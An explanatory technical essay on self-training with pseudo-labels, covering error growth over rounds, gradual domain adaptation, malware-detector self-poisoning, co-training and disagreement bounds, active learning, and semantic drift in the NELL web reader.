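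Stopping after two rounds would have given the best network here, but that requires a way to tell when to stop. For linear regression, Wu and colleagues derived an estimate of the error after each round that needs only the original labelled examples and corrects for the first model having already trained on them. In simulations, the estimate followed the U-shaped error curve and could be used to locate its lowest point.

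### When the data change gradually

So far the new inputs have come from the same source as the old ones, but in practice inputs often change over time, and a model trained once becomes out of date. Self-training is then more useful than when it only removes noise, because the model can follow the change in small steps, labelling slightly newer data each time and learning from it.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, tested this on portraits of American high-school students, which a network had to classify by gender. It learned from 2,000 labelled photographs taken between 1905 and 1935, and was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on ones from 1969 to 1973. The researchers had another 14,000 unlabelled photographs from the years between. They ran a similar test with handwritten digits, where the labelled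 images were almost upright and the final ones were rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. The table gives accuracy on the final images:

| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final images only | 77% | 33% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled images at once | 79% | 38% |
| Self-training step by step, in order | 84% | 88% |

At every step, the program discarded the 10% of images with the lowest confidence, though results were similar when it kept them. The order of the images mattered far more than the filter. A network trained on upright digits can label most digits correctly after a small rotation, and the next network then trains on those labels.

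The steps have to be small for each image. In another test, the share of rotated digits rose slowly from batch to batch, but every digit was either nearly upright or rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Accuracy was 33.5%, no better than retraining on the final images straight away.

### How fast errors can grow under gradual change

Kumar and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the error can grow. Their proof covers linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, and it assumes that:

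- at every step, some linear classifier separates most of the data with a certain clearance on either side of the boundary
- between steps, no example moves further than a fraction *q* of that clearance, with *q* below 1
- the share of each class stays the same
- the inputs are not too large on average.

They measured mistakes with a loss between 0 and 1 that also penalises correct answers too close to the boundary, so it is never lower than the error rate. In one step, the loss can grow by a factor of at most

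*β* = 2 / (1 − *q*),

plus a term for the best loss that any such classifier could achieve and a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. After *T* steps, the loss is at most *β*^(*T* + 1) times the sum of the first model's loss and a similar sampling term.

This *β* is a worst-case counterpart of *k*, and it is never below 2. If examples move by half the clearance at each step, *β* is 4. Starting from a loss of 0.1% and with unlimited data, the upper limit on the loss is about 26% after three steps. After four steps it is over 100%, so it no longer rules anything out.

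The exponential growth in the proof can actually occur. Kumar and colleagues constructed data that satisfy all the assumptions and on which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches one half. If the data don't change, the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. If each class forms a round, normally distributed cloud, a classifier that starts close to the best one can follow the clouds without accumulating error, given unlimited unlabelled data and small enough steps.

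Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a different limit, in which errors add up instead of multiplying. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the final error is at most

first model's error + *T* × Δ + *T* / √*n* + 1 / √(*nT*),

where Δ is the average distance between the data at one step and the next, and *n* is the number of examples per step. They allow a wider range of loss functions and measure change by an average distance, so a few outliers that move a long way have less effect. They still assume that inputs are bounded, that small changes in an input cause only limited changes in the classifier's output and the loss, and that the models are not too complex.

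In the recurrence, this limit corresponds to *k* = 1 with a fixed amount of new error at each step. It is much tighter than the earlier limit when there are many steps. It is still consistent with the example in which the loss keeps doubling, because doubling a tiny error adds little and the new limit allows some added error at every step. The earlier limit is better for a model that starts with no errors on perfectly separable data, because that limit stays at zero when data are unlimited.

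The formula also suggests a best number of steps. Dividing a given change into more steps makes each one smaller, but every step adds an error of about 1 / √*n* from learning on a limited sample. Wang, Li and Zhao varied the number of steps on four datasets, including the portraits and rotated digits, and found that the final error fell and then rose as the number increased.

### Why the new model has to differ from the old one

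In theory, a model that trains on its own labels can fit them perfectly without changing, so it may fail to adapt as the data change. Kumar and colleagues found that two choices helped prevent this.

One was regularisation, which restricts a model so that it can't fit its training data too closely. Switching it off during self-training cut accuracy from 84% to 46% on the rotated digits and from 83% to 77% on the portraits. More data did not make up for the lack of regularisation, although in ordinary training regularisation matters less as the training set grows.

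The other was to use hard pseudo-labels. With soft ones, which keep the model's probabilities, accuracy on the rotated digits was 44%. The old model already reproduces those probabilities, so training on them need not change it. Hard labels push the model to become more certain, which moves the boundary away from the new data. Growing certainty was a danger in the CIFAR-10 experiments by Arazo and colleagues. Greater certainty helps most when nearly all the labels are right, as they are after a small change in the data.

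### Long training on wrong labels: an experiment with speech

How long a model trains in each round can determine whether self-training works. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, using a text-to-speech program. Such a program can learn to emphasize a particular word or sound angry, but it needs recordings labeled for emphasis or emotion, which are expensive.

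The researchers first trained the program on a small labelled set. To label a new recording, they kept the program fixed and searched for the label that let it best reproduce the recording. They accepted all these pseudo-labels, without a threshold, and trained the program further on them and the human labels together. Then they relabelled the recordings and repeated the process. In each round the program went through the data 3, 10 or 50 times.

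They measured the labels' quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of words labelled as stressed that really were stressed with the share of stressed words that the program found. A perfect score is 1. With human labels for 1% of the training data and 50 passes per round, the F1 score for stressed words fell from about 0.45 to about 0.24. For emotions, 50 passes made the labels worse than the first model's at every amount of human-labelled data they tried.

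Ten passes gave the most reliable results, though three sometimes did better in later rounds. Sanders and colleagues cite earlier findings that neural networks learn simple patterns first and memorise noise later. That fits the results, because a short round lets the program learn what most labels have in common before it has time to learn the mistakes.

Even with ten passes, self-training helped only when the amount of labelled data was within a certain range. With 50 recordings labelled for emotion, the model's labels did not improve. With 1% of the data labelled, F1 rose from about 0.33 to 0.40, and with 5% from about 0.35 to more than 0.45, mostly in the first round. With 20% labelled, self-training no longer helped.

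The researchers therefore tested every round's labels on a checked sample, picked the round with the best labels, and trained a new model from scratch on those labels and the original human ones, instead of using the model from the last round. For comparison, they trained another new model on the labels from the first pass. In listening tests, people preferred the model with the later labels about 68% of the time for stressed words with 1% labelled, and 63% of the time for emotions with 5% labelled. The two models tied for emotions with 1% labelled. Since both models started from scratch, the tests support choosing the best round but don't measure how much the fresh start contributed.

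### DroidEvolver: a malware detector that poisoned itself

Malware keeps changing because its developers try to evade detection, and experts can't label every new app. *DroidEvolver* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposed an Android malware detector that updates itself without human labels.

DroidEvolver has a pool of five linear models. According to *MORPH* (Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues, 2024), the pool's joint prediction for a new app becomes the pseudo-label, and the system looks for models that have drifted away from the pool and retrains them to agree with the others.

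In the first evaluation of DroidEvolver, Xu and colleagues trained it on 6,286 apps from 2011 and used it to classify 57,539 apps from the next five years. They reported an F1 score of 95.27%, which fell by an average of only 1.06% a year.

Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) retested the system in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection* after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. This time its performance fell quickly because it learned from its own wrong labels, which they call self-poisoning. According to *ADAPT* (2025), a later malware detection paper, the biases included an unrealistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps, and the drop was sudden and severe.

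About half of the apps in the original dataset were malicious, whereas most apps in the real world are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malicious apps and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 475 malicious apps and 25 harmless ones, so 5% of its "malware" labels are wrong. If only 100 of the 1,000 are malicious, it flags 95 malicious apps and 45 harmless ones, so 32% of its "malware" labels are wrong. The F1 score falls from 95% to 79% although the detector is the same. A system that trains on these labels then learns from "malware" examples that are wrong far more often.

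Using five models did not prevent this. When the pool's label is wrong and one model's label is right, retraining pushes that model towards the mistake. The models then agree more often, and their agreement becomes weaker evidence that a label is correct.

Kan and colleagues built an improved version, DroidEvolver++, and recommended accepting only high-quality pseudo-labels. They still considered the approach promising, but *ADAPT* reports that DroidEvolver++ also deteriorates rapidly after a short time if it relies on pseudo-labels alone. The paper's method adds confidence thresholds that adapt to the data, and mixup to reduce overconfidence.

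### Fresh human labels and fresh starts

Human labels can limit the damage from repeated retraining. Existing labels keep the model's predictions close to human judgment on known cases, and new labels correct the model where the data have changed.

Alam and colleagues used both. Their detector retrains every month, and half of each training batch consists of originally labelled apps. If halving the influence of the pseudo-labels also halved *k*, say from 0.9 to 0.45, the final error in the recurrence would fall from 20% to 3.6%. New malware tends to look harmless to an old detector, so the system accepts the label "harmless" only for the apps with the highest confidence. It accepts "malware" at a lower threshold, to include new kinds of malware that the model is less sure about. The lower threshold works only if the detector rarely flags harmless apps. In their tests, the method did better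 than earlier self-updating detectors, and combining it with expert labelling reduced the number of labels that experts had to supply.

New human labels do not remove the problem entirely. *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2023) achieved the best results at the time for a detector with a labelling budget of 1%. F1 scores can reach 99% when the data don't change, but the paper reports that performance still fell well short of that when they did. It also describes a new risk that attackers can design apps the system is likely to send to an expert. Even if the expert labels them correctly, training on these apps may gradually shift the decision boundary so that other malware gets through.

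Another remedy is to start again with a new model and the original labels, so that mistakes can't pass through a long chain of models. A new model isn't enough without those labels. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Wu and colleagues, every network started from scratch, but the error still rose after the second round because the new networks trained only on pseudo-labels.

Starting again is a problem when the data have changed a lot, because a model trained only on old labels has to label the newest data in one step. On the portraits, this gave 77% accuracy, compared with 84% for small steps. The malware detector in *LFreeDA* (2025) is designed to avoid both problems. It periodically trains a new labelling model from scratch on the original labelled apps and recent unlabelled ones, so the model can learn what old and new apps have in common before it assigns any pseudo-labels.

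## Two classifiers that check each other

A classifier that trains on its own labels also trains on its own mistakes. A second classifier can interrupt this if it makes different mistakes. One way to do this is to give the two classifiers different information about each input and have each label data for the other.

### Co-training on web pages

Blum and Mitchell introduced this method, which they named co-training, in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998). They wanted a program to find course home pages among 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four American universities. They treated the words on a page and the words in the links that point to it as two kinds of evidence, which they called views. For example, if a link reads "my advisor", the page it points to probably belongs to a faculty member, regardless of the page's text.

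The program started with 12 labelled pages, of which three were course home pages. It then repeated these steps 30 times:

1. Train one classifier on the page words and another on the link words, using all the labels so far.
2. From a random pool of 75 unlabelled pages, take the page that each classifier most confidently labels "course" and the three it most confidently labels "other".
3. Add these pages and their pseudo-labels to a training set that both classifiers share, and refill the pool.

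There is no acceptance threshold. The program takes each classifier's top four labels in every round, however confident they are, which adds up to at most 240 pseudo-labels. Blum and Mitchell tested the result on 263 other pages and averaged five runs:

| Classifier | Error with 12 labels only | Error after co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page words | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link words | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Both combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

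Labelling every page "other" would give an error rate of 22%. The link classifier improved little, perhaps because links contain few words. Blum and Mitchell did not report how many pseudo-labels were wrong. They also did not compare their method with ordinary self-training, so it's unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from having two classifiers.

### The two conditions for co-training

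Blum and Mitchell's theory requires each view to be sufficient, meaning that either one alone would allow correct classification given enough labels. It also requires the views to be independent given the label. For example, among course pages, the words on a page must not help predict the words in the links to it, and the same must hold among non-course pages.

Independence matters because it turns one classifier's mistakes into random noise for the other. Suppose 20% of pages are course pages, and a certain phrase appears in the links to 10% of all pages. Of those linked pages, 60% are course pages, so if a program labels all of them "course", 40% of its labels are wrong. But if the views are independent, the wrongly labelled pages are a random sample of the non-course pages. Suppose the word "homework" is on half of all course pages and a tenth of the rest. Then it is on 34% of the pages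 labelled "course" and 16% of the remaining ones, so the page classifier can still learn that "homework" is a sign of a course page.

Without independence, the wrongly labeled pages may have something in common. If they are all archives of old exams, the page classifier will learn that exam archives are course pages, just as a classifier can learn a consistent mistake about foxes in snow.

Blum and Mitchell proved that, under independence, one weak clue like this phrase is enough to learn an accurate classifier from unlabelled data alone, provided the type of classifier can cope with random labelling errors. They admit that such a strong result makes independence look less plausible. Later results require much less than independence, but each classifier can gain from the other's labels only if there are inputs on which one is confident and the other isn't.

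Yarowsky's program for distinguishing word senses also fits this scheme. For the word "plant", one view is the surrounding words and the other is the document that contains it.

### How disagreement can limit the error rate

When two classifiers use independent views, only the true label can make them agree more often than chance. *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2001) uses this to calculate an upper limit on a classifier's error rate from unlabelled data.

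Take the inputs that the second classifier labels "fox", and let *d* be the share of them to which the first classifier gives a different label. If *d* is below one half for every class and the data are unlimited, the first classifier's error rate on real foxes is at most

*d* / (1 − 2*d*).

If the classifiers disagree on 2% of these inputs, the error rate is at most 2.1%. With limited data, the formula includes an allowance for sampling error, which is larger for more complex classifiers.

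Unlabelled data can't show which class is which. Two classifiers that both label every fox "dog" and every dog "fox" agree perfectly, so people still have to label a few examples to attach the right names.

The theorem also supports acceptance thresholds, because it allows a classifier to leave inputs unlabelled and measures error only on the inputs the classifier labels. A classifier that labels few inputs, nearly all correctly, can have a provably low error rate. If it had to guess on the rest, its overall error rate would be close to one half, and it would lose the guarantee.

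### Fewer disagreements can mean more hidden errors

Suppose two classifiers each get 10% of inputs wrong on a task with two equally common classes. A system accepts a label when they agree and escalates the input when they don't. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of inputs, both are right on 81%, and they disagree on the other 18%. The system therefore accepts labels for 82% of inputs, and about 1.2% of those labels (1 in 82) are wrong.

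Now suppose the errors are correlated. If each classifier has error rate *e* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then both are wrong on a share

*e*² + *ρ* × *e* × (1 − *e*)

of inputs. A correlation of 0 means independent errors, and a correlation of 1 means that the two classifiers are always wrong together. With *e* at 10%:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Disagree | Accepted error rate | Error limit from disagreement |
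|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% | 1.2% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 14.4% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 3.6% | 8.5% | 3.9% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the system escalates 90 of every 1,000 inputs instead of 180, but it accepts 55 wrong labels instead of 10.

The last column applies the formula of Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, which is valid only in the first row. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit still happens to be above the true error rate of 10%. At 0.8, the limit is 3.9%, so anyone who relied on it would think the classifiers made fewer than half as many errors as they do.

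Disagreement can therefore fall because the classifiers have improved or because they have come to share mistakes. Co-training makes shared mistakes more likely over time, since both classifiers train on the same pseudo-labels. The five models in DroidEvolver came to share mistakes in a similar way. To tell the two cases apart, people have to label a random sample of the inputs where the classifiers agree.

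### Asking a person when the classifiers disagree

Co-training uses the second view to produce more pseudo-labels. Muslea and colleagues used it to choose which inputs a person should label, a method they introduced in *Selective Sampling with Co-Testing*. The basic version picks a random input on which the two views' classifiers disagree, asks for its label, and retrains both classifiers. In *Selective sampling with redundant views*, they applied the method to several tasks, including web-page classification.

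Every answer about a disagreement corrects at least one classifier. In the example with independent errors, a person who labels random inputs finds a mistake by the first classifier 10% of the time. On inputs where the classifiers disagree, the first is wrong half the time and the second is wrong the other half.

Query by committee needs only one view. At each step it draws some classifiers at random from all those of a given type that fit the labels so far, and sends an input for labeling if they disagree on it. If it draws two and the possible classifiers split evenly between "fox" and "dog", the two disagree half the time. If 90% of the possible classifiers give "fox", the two disagree only 18% of the time. The method therefore sends inputs for labeling more often when they divide the possible classifiers more evenly.

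In 1997, Freund, Seung and colleagues found that query by committee can need exponentially fewer labels than training on random examples (recounted in Hanneke, 2011, *Activized Learning*). For flat boundaries through evenly spread data with *D* features, reaching an error rate of *ε* takes about *D* × ln(1/*ε*) labels instead of *D* / *ε*. With 10 features and a target error rate of 1%, that is about 46 labels instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

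### The rule of Cohn, Atlas and Ladner

Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994) proposed a more cautious rule in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*. The program asks for an input's label if any two classifiers that fit all the labels so far would label it differently. They call the set of such inputs the region of uncertainty. Outside this region, all classifiers that fit the labels agree, so the program can infer the label without asking.

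One network's confidence is a poor substitute for this region. Cohn and colleagues considered the simpler rule of requesting labels for inputs to which a single network gives a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. But a network tends to draw sharp boundaries even where it has seen no data. In their example, the positive inputs formed two separate areas, and the first random sample contained none from the area on the right. After ten rounds of requests, the program had concentrated on the left and still had not found the other area. The network was confident about the area on the right because it had fitted one boundary, although many others would have fitted the labels equally well.

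Keeping track of every possible network is impractical, so Cohn and colleagues approximated the region with two networks. One labels as many inputs positive as the known labels allow, and the other labels as few as possible. The program selects inputs on which they differ for labeling. On three tasks, this gave significantly better accuracy on new inputs than random sampling.

### Why ten questions can label 1,000 points

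A simple case shows how much the rule can save. Suppose 1,000 animals of different lengths stand in a row from shortest to longest. All the animals up to some unknown point are cats, and the rest are foxes. The boundary can be in 1,001 places: before the first animal, after the last, or in one of the 999 gaps between them. Each place corresponds to one possible classifier.

A program that can choose its questions should ask about the animal in the middle of the remaining places. If the answer is "cat", the boundary must be further along the row, and if it is "fox", the boundary must be earlier. Each answer leaves at most half the places, rounded up:

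1,001 → 501 → 251 → 126 → 63 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1.

Ten questions are therefore always enough. Nine are not, because nine answers with two possibilities each can distinguish only 2⁹ = 512 places.

The 990 inferred labels are all correct. Every answer is true, so none rules out the true boundary. When only one boundary is left, it must be the true one, so the labels it implies are correct. Labels that the program infers earlier are also correct, because if all the remaining boundaries imply the same label for an animal, the true boundary implies it too.

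Cohn and colleagues' rule can take the animals in any order instead of looking for the middle, and it requests a label for each animal that the remaining boundaries would label differently. If the order is random and half the animals are cats, it requests about 14 labels on average. The inferred labels are correct for the same reason. Labeling ten random animals instead would leave about 180 undetermined.

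### What one wrong answer does to the proof

The proof holds only if every answer is consistent with the true boundary. Suppose the first 700 animals are cats and the program starts by asking about number 500. If the expert mistakenly answers "fox", the program infers that all the longer animals are foxes too. It then searches among the first 499, gets the answer "cat" every time, and puts the boundary just before number 500. The one wrong answer produces 201 wrong labels, including the expert's own. No later answer contradicts the mistake, because the program never asks about the longer animals.

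The proof also fails when the expert is always right but the classes overlap. If some foxes are shorter than some cats, no boundary fits every true label, and a single unusual animal can rule out the best boundary. Such animals are most common near the boundary, where the program selects most of the animals for the expert to label.

Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni (2007), in *A general agnostic active learning algorithm*, repaired the method by requiring stronger evidence before the program infers a label. The program keeps inferred labels in one set and the expert's answers in another. For each new input, it does the following:

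1. Find the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the expert's answers among those that match all the inferred labels and label the new input "cat".
2. Do the same with "fox" as the new input's label.
3. Compare the two classifiers' error rates on all the labels so far. If one is higher by more than a required gap Δ, infer the other classifier's label for the input. If not, ask the expert.

A single odd answer now adds only one mistake to a classifier's total and can't rule it out. The required gap is

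Δ = *β*² + *β* × (√*e*₁ + √*e*₂),

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the two error rates. The term *β* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 / √*n* as the number of inputs so far, *n*, grows.

Suppose labelling a new animal "cat" gives an error rate of 3% and labelling it "fox" gives 12%, a gap of 9 percentage points. For a boundary on a line and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, the required gap after 1,000 animals is about 33 points, so the program requests a label from the expert. After 10,000 animals the required gap is 8.6 points, so the program infers "cat".

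Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni proved that, with high probability, every inferred label matches the prediction of the best classifier of the chosen type. This is weaker than the earlier guarantee, because the best classifier is sometimes wrong where the classes overlap. Still, the inferred labels are more useful than the expert's for finding that classifier, since the expert's labels can conflict with its predictions.

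Noise also reduces the savings. Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni cite a result by Kääriäinen that for some data, if the best possible error rate is *ν*, any method needs on the order of (*ν* / *ε*)² labels to come within *ε* of it. If *ν* is 10%, coming within 1 percentage point takes about 100 labels and within 0.1 percentage points about 10,000, ignoring a constant factor. Their own method never needs many more labels than ordinary training on random examples, and in favourable cases needs far fewer.

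A self-training system often has to label every input as it arrives, and mistakes along the way matter. Huang, Salgia and Zhao (2019), in *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings*, developed a version for this situation. Its expected number of mistakes, beyond those the best classifier would make, stays below one half in total, however many inputs arrive. The proof assumes that the best possible classifier is among those under consideration and that few inputs are close to ambiguous. For *T* inputs, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to

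*T*^((2 − 2*α*)/(2 − *α*)) × (ln *T*)²,

where *α* is between 0 and 1 and is higher when fewer inputs are ambiguous. When *α* is 1, only the logarithmic part remains. When *α* is 0.5, the number of questions grows roughly as *T*^(2/3).

### Learning where a cheap labeller is wrong

So far an expert has answered every question. A cheaper labeller could answer some of them if there were a way to tell which answers to trust. *Active Learning from Weak and Strong Labelers* (Zhang and Chaudhuri, 2015) gives the example of medical images, which an experienced physician labels accurately at a high cost and a trainee labels cheaply with occasional mistakes. The cheaper labeller could also be another classifier.

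An obvious approach is to have a physician and a trainee both label some images, then train a "difference classifier" to predict where their labels differ. The physician then labels the images where the classifier predicts a difference, and the trainee labels the rest.

Suppose the trainee would mislabel 100 of 1,000 images, and the difference classifier picks out 80 of them. The other 20 enter the training set with wrong labels. If they all show the same kind of small fracture, the final classifier will learn to miss such fractures. Labelling more images this way won't help, because 2% of them will have the same error. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the difference classifier under a strict limit on how many differences it can miss. Within that limit, they minimise the number of images that go to the physician, since false alarms create extra work.

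Meeting such a strict limit everywhere would require many images labeled by both people. Zhang and Chaudhuri therefore train the difference classifier only on images in the current region of uncertainty, since the program infers the other labels. If the region contains a tenth of the images, they need about a tenth as many double labels. The region shrinks during training, so they train a new difference classifier at each stage and tighten the limit.

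They proved that the final classifier comes as close as desired to the best one of its type, provided that some difference classifier can meet the limit. The physician saves work if the trainee is reliable on a fair share of the images near the boundary between classes, but ends up labelling nearly everything in the later stages if the trainee is accurate only on easy images. The method also works less well if the trainee's mistakes are random, because a difference classifier has no pattern to learn.

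### Estimating accuracy from agreement among three classifiers

The agreement rate between two classifiers can put a bound on their error rates. With three classifiers whose errors are independent, the error rates can be calculated exactly from the agreement rates. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, 2014) derives the equations for tasks with two classes.

Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and both are wrong on a share *e*₁₂ of inputs, they agree on a share

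*a*₁₂ = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

If the errors are independent, *e*₁₂ equals *e*₁ × *e*₂, and the equation becomes

2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁) × (1 − 2*e*₂).

One such equation can't determine two error rates. A third classifier provides three equations for three unknowns, and the solution for the first classifier is

*e*₁ = ½ × [1 − √((2*a*₁₂ − 1) × (2*a*₁₃ − 1) / (2*a*₂₃ − 1))].

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The expression under the root is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so *e*₁ is ½ × (1 − 0.8) = 10%. The corresponding formulas give 20% for the second classifier and 30% for the third. The method works only under the assumption that every classifier is better than chance, because error rates of 90%, 80% and 70% would produce the same agreement.

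Correlated errors make the estimated error rates too low. If three classifiers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, each pair agrees on 91% of inputs. The formula then gives each classifier an error rate of 4.7%, less than half the true rate.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested the method on classifiers from NELL, a program that learned facts from web pages. The classifiers predicted whether a noun phrase belonged to a category such as "city" or "river". One used the adjectives that appeared with the noun phrase, another used the verbs, a third used the other words and phrases around it, and a fourth used its spelling. They had about 20,000 labelled phrases for each of 15 categories, hid the labels, and compared the estimated error rates with the true ones.

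When three classifiers were used and their errors were assumed to be independent, the estimates were off by 2.82 percentage points on average, and some were impossible values. Pairs of classifiers were wrong together about nine times as often, on average, as independence would predict. When errors are rare, even a modest correlation can produce a ratio this high. For two classifiers that are each wrong 2% of the time, the correlation would be only about 0.17.

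The researchers then dropped the assumption and used all four classifiers. This gives 11 equations, one for each group of two or more classifiers, but 15 unknowns, because each group's rate of shared errors is now unknown, as well as each classifier's own error rate. Many solutions fit, so they used the one with errors as close to independent as the observed agreement allows. The average difference from the true error rates fell to 0.49 points, and the estimates ranked the four classifiers correctly in every category. Even with 50 phrases per category, the estimates were off by only 0.82 points.

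The method was less accurate on a harder task, in which classifiers used brain scans to identify which of two story passages someone was reading. Its estimates were off by 4.4 points with eight classifiers and by 11 points with four. The method still assumes that the most independent solution is correct, so it will underestimate the errors of classifiers that share many mistakes.

*Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data: A Probabilistic Logic Approach* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) combines agreement between classifiers with logical rules about categories, such as that nothing can be both a city and an animal. If all the "city" classifiers and all the "animal" classifiers accept the same phrase, at least one group must be wrong, even though the classifiers within each group agree. Such a conflict can expose shared mistakes, which were a problem for NELL in practice.

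## NELL, a web reader that taught itself for seven years

The Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL, was a program that collected facts from web pages and trained itself on them. Tom Mitchell, one of the two inventors of co-training, led the team that built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Mitchell's *Never Ending Language Learning* gives its starting date as 12 January 2010. By July 2017 it had completed 1,064 rounds of self-training, far more than any of the systems above.

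### Four components that share one set of facts

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes the first version of NELL. It sorted noun phrases into 123 categories, such as cities, scientists and baked goods. It also looked for pairs of phrases that fitted one of 55 relations, such as a company and its product. The researchers supplied 10 to 15 correct examples for each category and relation, plus five text patterns for each category and five wrong examples for each relation.

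Four components proposed new facts:

- The pattern learner searched 2 billion sentences for wording that often surrounds known examples. From known newspapers it learned "op-ed page of X", and then it looked for other phrases in the place of X.
- The list reader searched the web for known examples and found lists and tables that contained them. The other entries became candidates.
- The word-form classifier judged a phrase by its words, capital letters and endings. A phrase that ends in "peak", for instance, is more likely to be a mountain. It checked candidates from other components and backed those to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75.
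- The rule learner looked for regularities among the relations, such as that athletes in the NBA play basketball.

The program added the accepted facts, which the team called beliefs, to a shared knowledge base. The components retrained on this knowledge base in the next round, so the beliefs were NELL's pseudo-labels.

People had only one regular task in this version, which was to review the rules that the rule learner proposed every tenth round. Each review took a few minutes, and they approved 92% of the rules. One rejected rule would have classified any blog in the media business as a New York newspaper.

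### The acceptance rule

A candidate became a belief if one component gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower probabilities. It also had to pass two checks:

- A phrase could not join a category if it already belonged to one that excludes it. Something that is already a city can't become a sport.
- Both phrases in a relation had to be at least candidates for the right categories, and neither could already belong to a category that excludes the right one.

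The program could accept up to 250 new beliefs per category or relation in each round, but rarely reached that limit. It never withdrew a belief it had accepted.

The probabilities did not come from a checked sample. For the pattern learner, the team used the formula

probability = 1 − 0.5^*c*,

where *c* is the number of accepted patterns in which the phrase appears. Two patterns give 0.75, three give 0.875 and four give 0.9375, so the pattern learner needed four to get a phrase accepted without support. The list reader used the same formula, with page layouts in place of patterns.

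The formula in effect assumes that each pattern is wrong half the time, independently of the others. If the components' errors are also independent, two components that each give a phrase a probability of 0.75 are both wrong 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time, the same error that the formula gives for four patterns. Both routes to acceptance therefore depended on independent errors, which is why Carlson and colleagues listed uncorrelated errors among their design principles.

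### Semantic drift

The exclusion and type checks were meant to prevent semantic drift, in which wrong members of a category bring in more wrong members and the category's meaning gradually changes. In Mitchell's example, a program starts with Paris, Pittsburgh and Seattle as examples of cities and learns the patterns "mayor of X" and "live in X". The second pattern finds San Francisco, but also "denial", from the phrase "live in denial". With "denial" among the cities, the program learns the pattern "traits such as X", which brings in "anxiety" and "selfishness".

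A category can drift quickly because one wrong member can produce a pattern that adds dozens more. In the recurrence for repeated self-training, *k* would then be well above 1 for that category, even if it is low for the others.

Learning many categories together makes drift less likely. If the program already has "denial" as an emotion, and emotions exclude cities, the check stops it from becoming a city. The emotions also serve as negative examples, so the program can discard a pattern that picks up many of them. Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Never Ending Learning*, report a test of this on 200 million web pages, with 44 categories and 27 relations. Precision is the share of accepted facts that are correct, or 100% minus the accepted error rate. After ten rounds it was:

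| Method | Categories | Relations |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone, without checks | 41% | 69% |
| Lists and tables alone, without checks | 59% | 91% |
| Both methods, coupled | 90% | 95% |

*Coupled Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlson, 2010) combined the two methods by accepting only facts that both had found, which gave higher precision than either method alone. NELL's rule was looser, since it could accept a fact from a single component.

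### The first 67 days

In its first 67 days NELL completed 66 rounds and accepted 242,453 beliefs, 95% of them about categories. To estimate precision, the researchers drew 100 random beliefs from each third of the run and judged them by hand. The last column follows from the other two:

| Rounds | New beliefs | Precision | Estimated wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
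| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

Overall precision was 74%, so the knowledge base ended with about 64,000 wrong beliefs. With samples of 100, each estimate could be off by up to about 10 points. The fall from 90% to 57% is much too large to be chance, but the second drop, from 71% to 57%, is only just large enough to rule out chance.

The decline was very uneven. Carlson and colleagues also picked seven categories and seven relations at random and judged 25 beliefs from each period. Some of the results:

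| Category or relation | Precision, rounds 1–22 | 23–44 | 45–66 | New beliefs, rounds 1–22 | 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1,384 | 748 |
| City | 92% | 80% | 96% | 4,311 | 1,002 |
| Magazine | 96% | 68% | 80% | 1,235 | 664 |
| Card game | 40% | 20% | 0% | 584 | 2,472 |
| Team won trophy | 88% | 72% | 44% | 119 | 174 |
| Type of product | 28% | 44% | 20% | 35 | 195 |

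The card games came largely from casino spam, which led the program to accept phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". For product types, it paired names with loosely related nouns, such as Microsoft Office with "PC". The type check could not catch these errors because it required only that the second phrase be an "item".

Card games account for almost all of the decline in precision among the seven categories. Weighted by the number of new beliefs, their combined precision fell from 92% in the first period to 58% in the last, close to the figures for NELL as a whole. Without card games, it fell only from 95% to 94%. The program was running out of new cities and record labels, but it kept finding more spam, so card games grew from 6% of the new beliefs in these categories to 38%. Seven categories are too few to show that the other 116 followed the same pattern. But checking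 25 card games in the first period was enough to reveal the problem, and the program could have stopped adding to that category.

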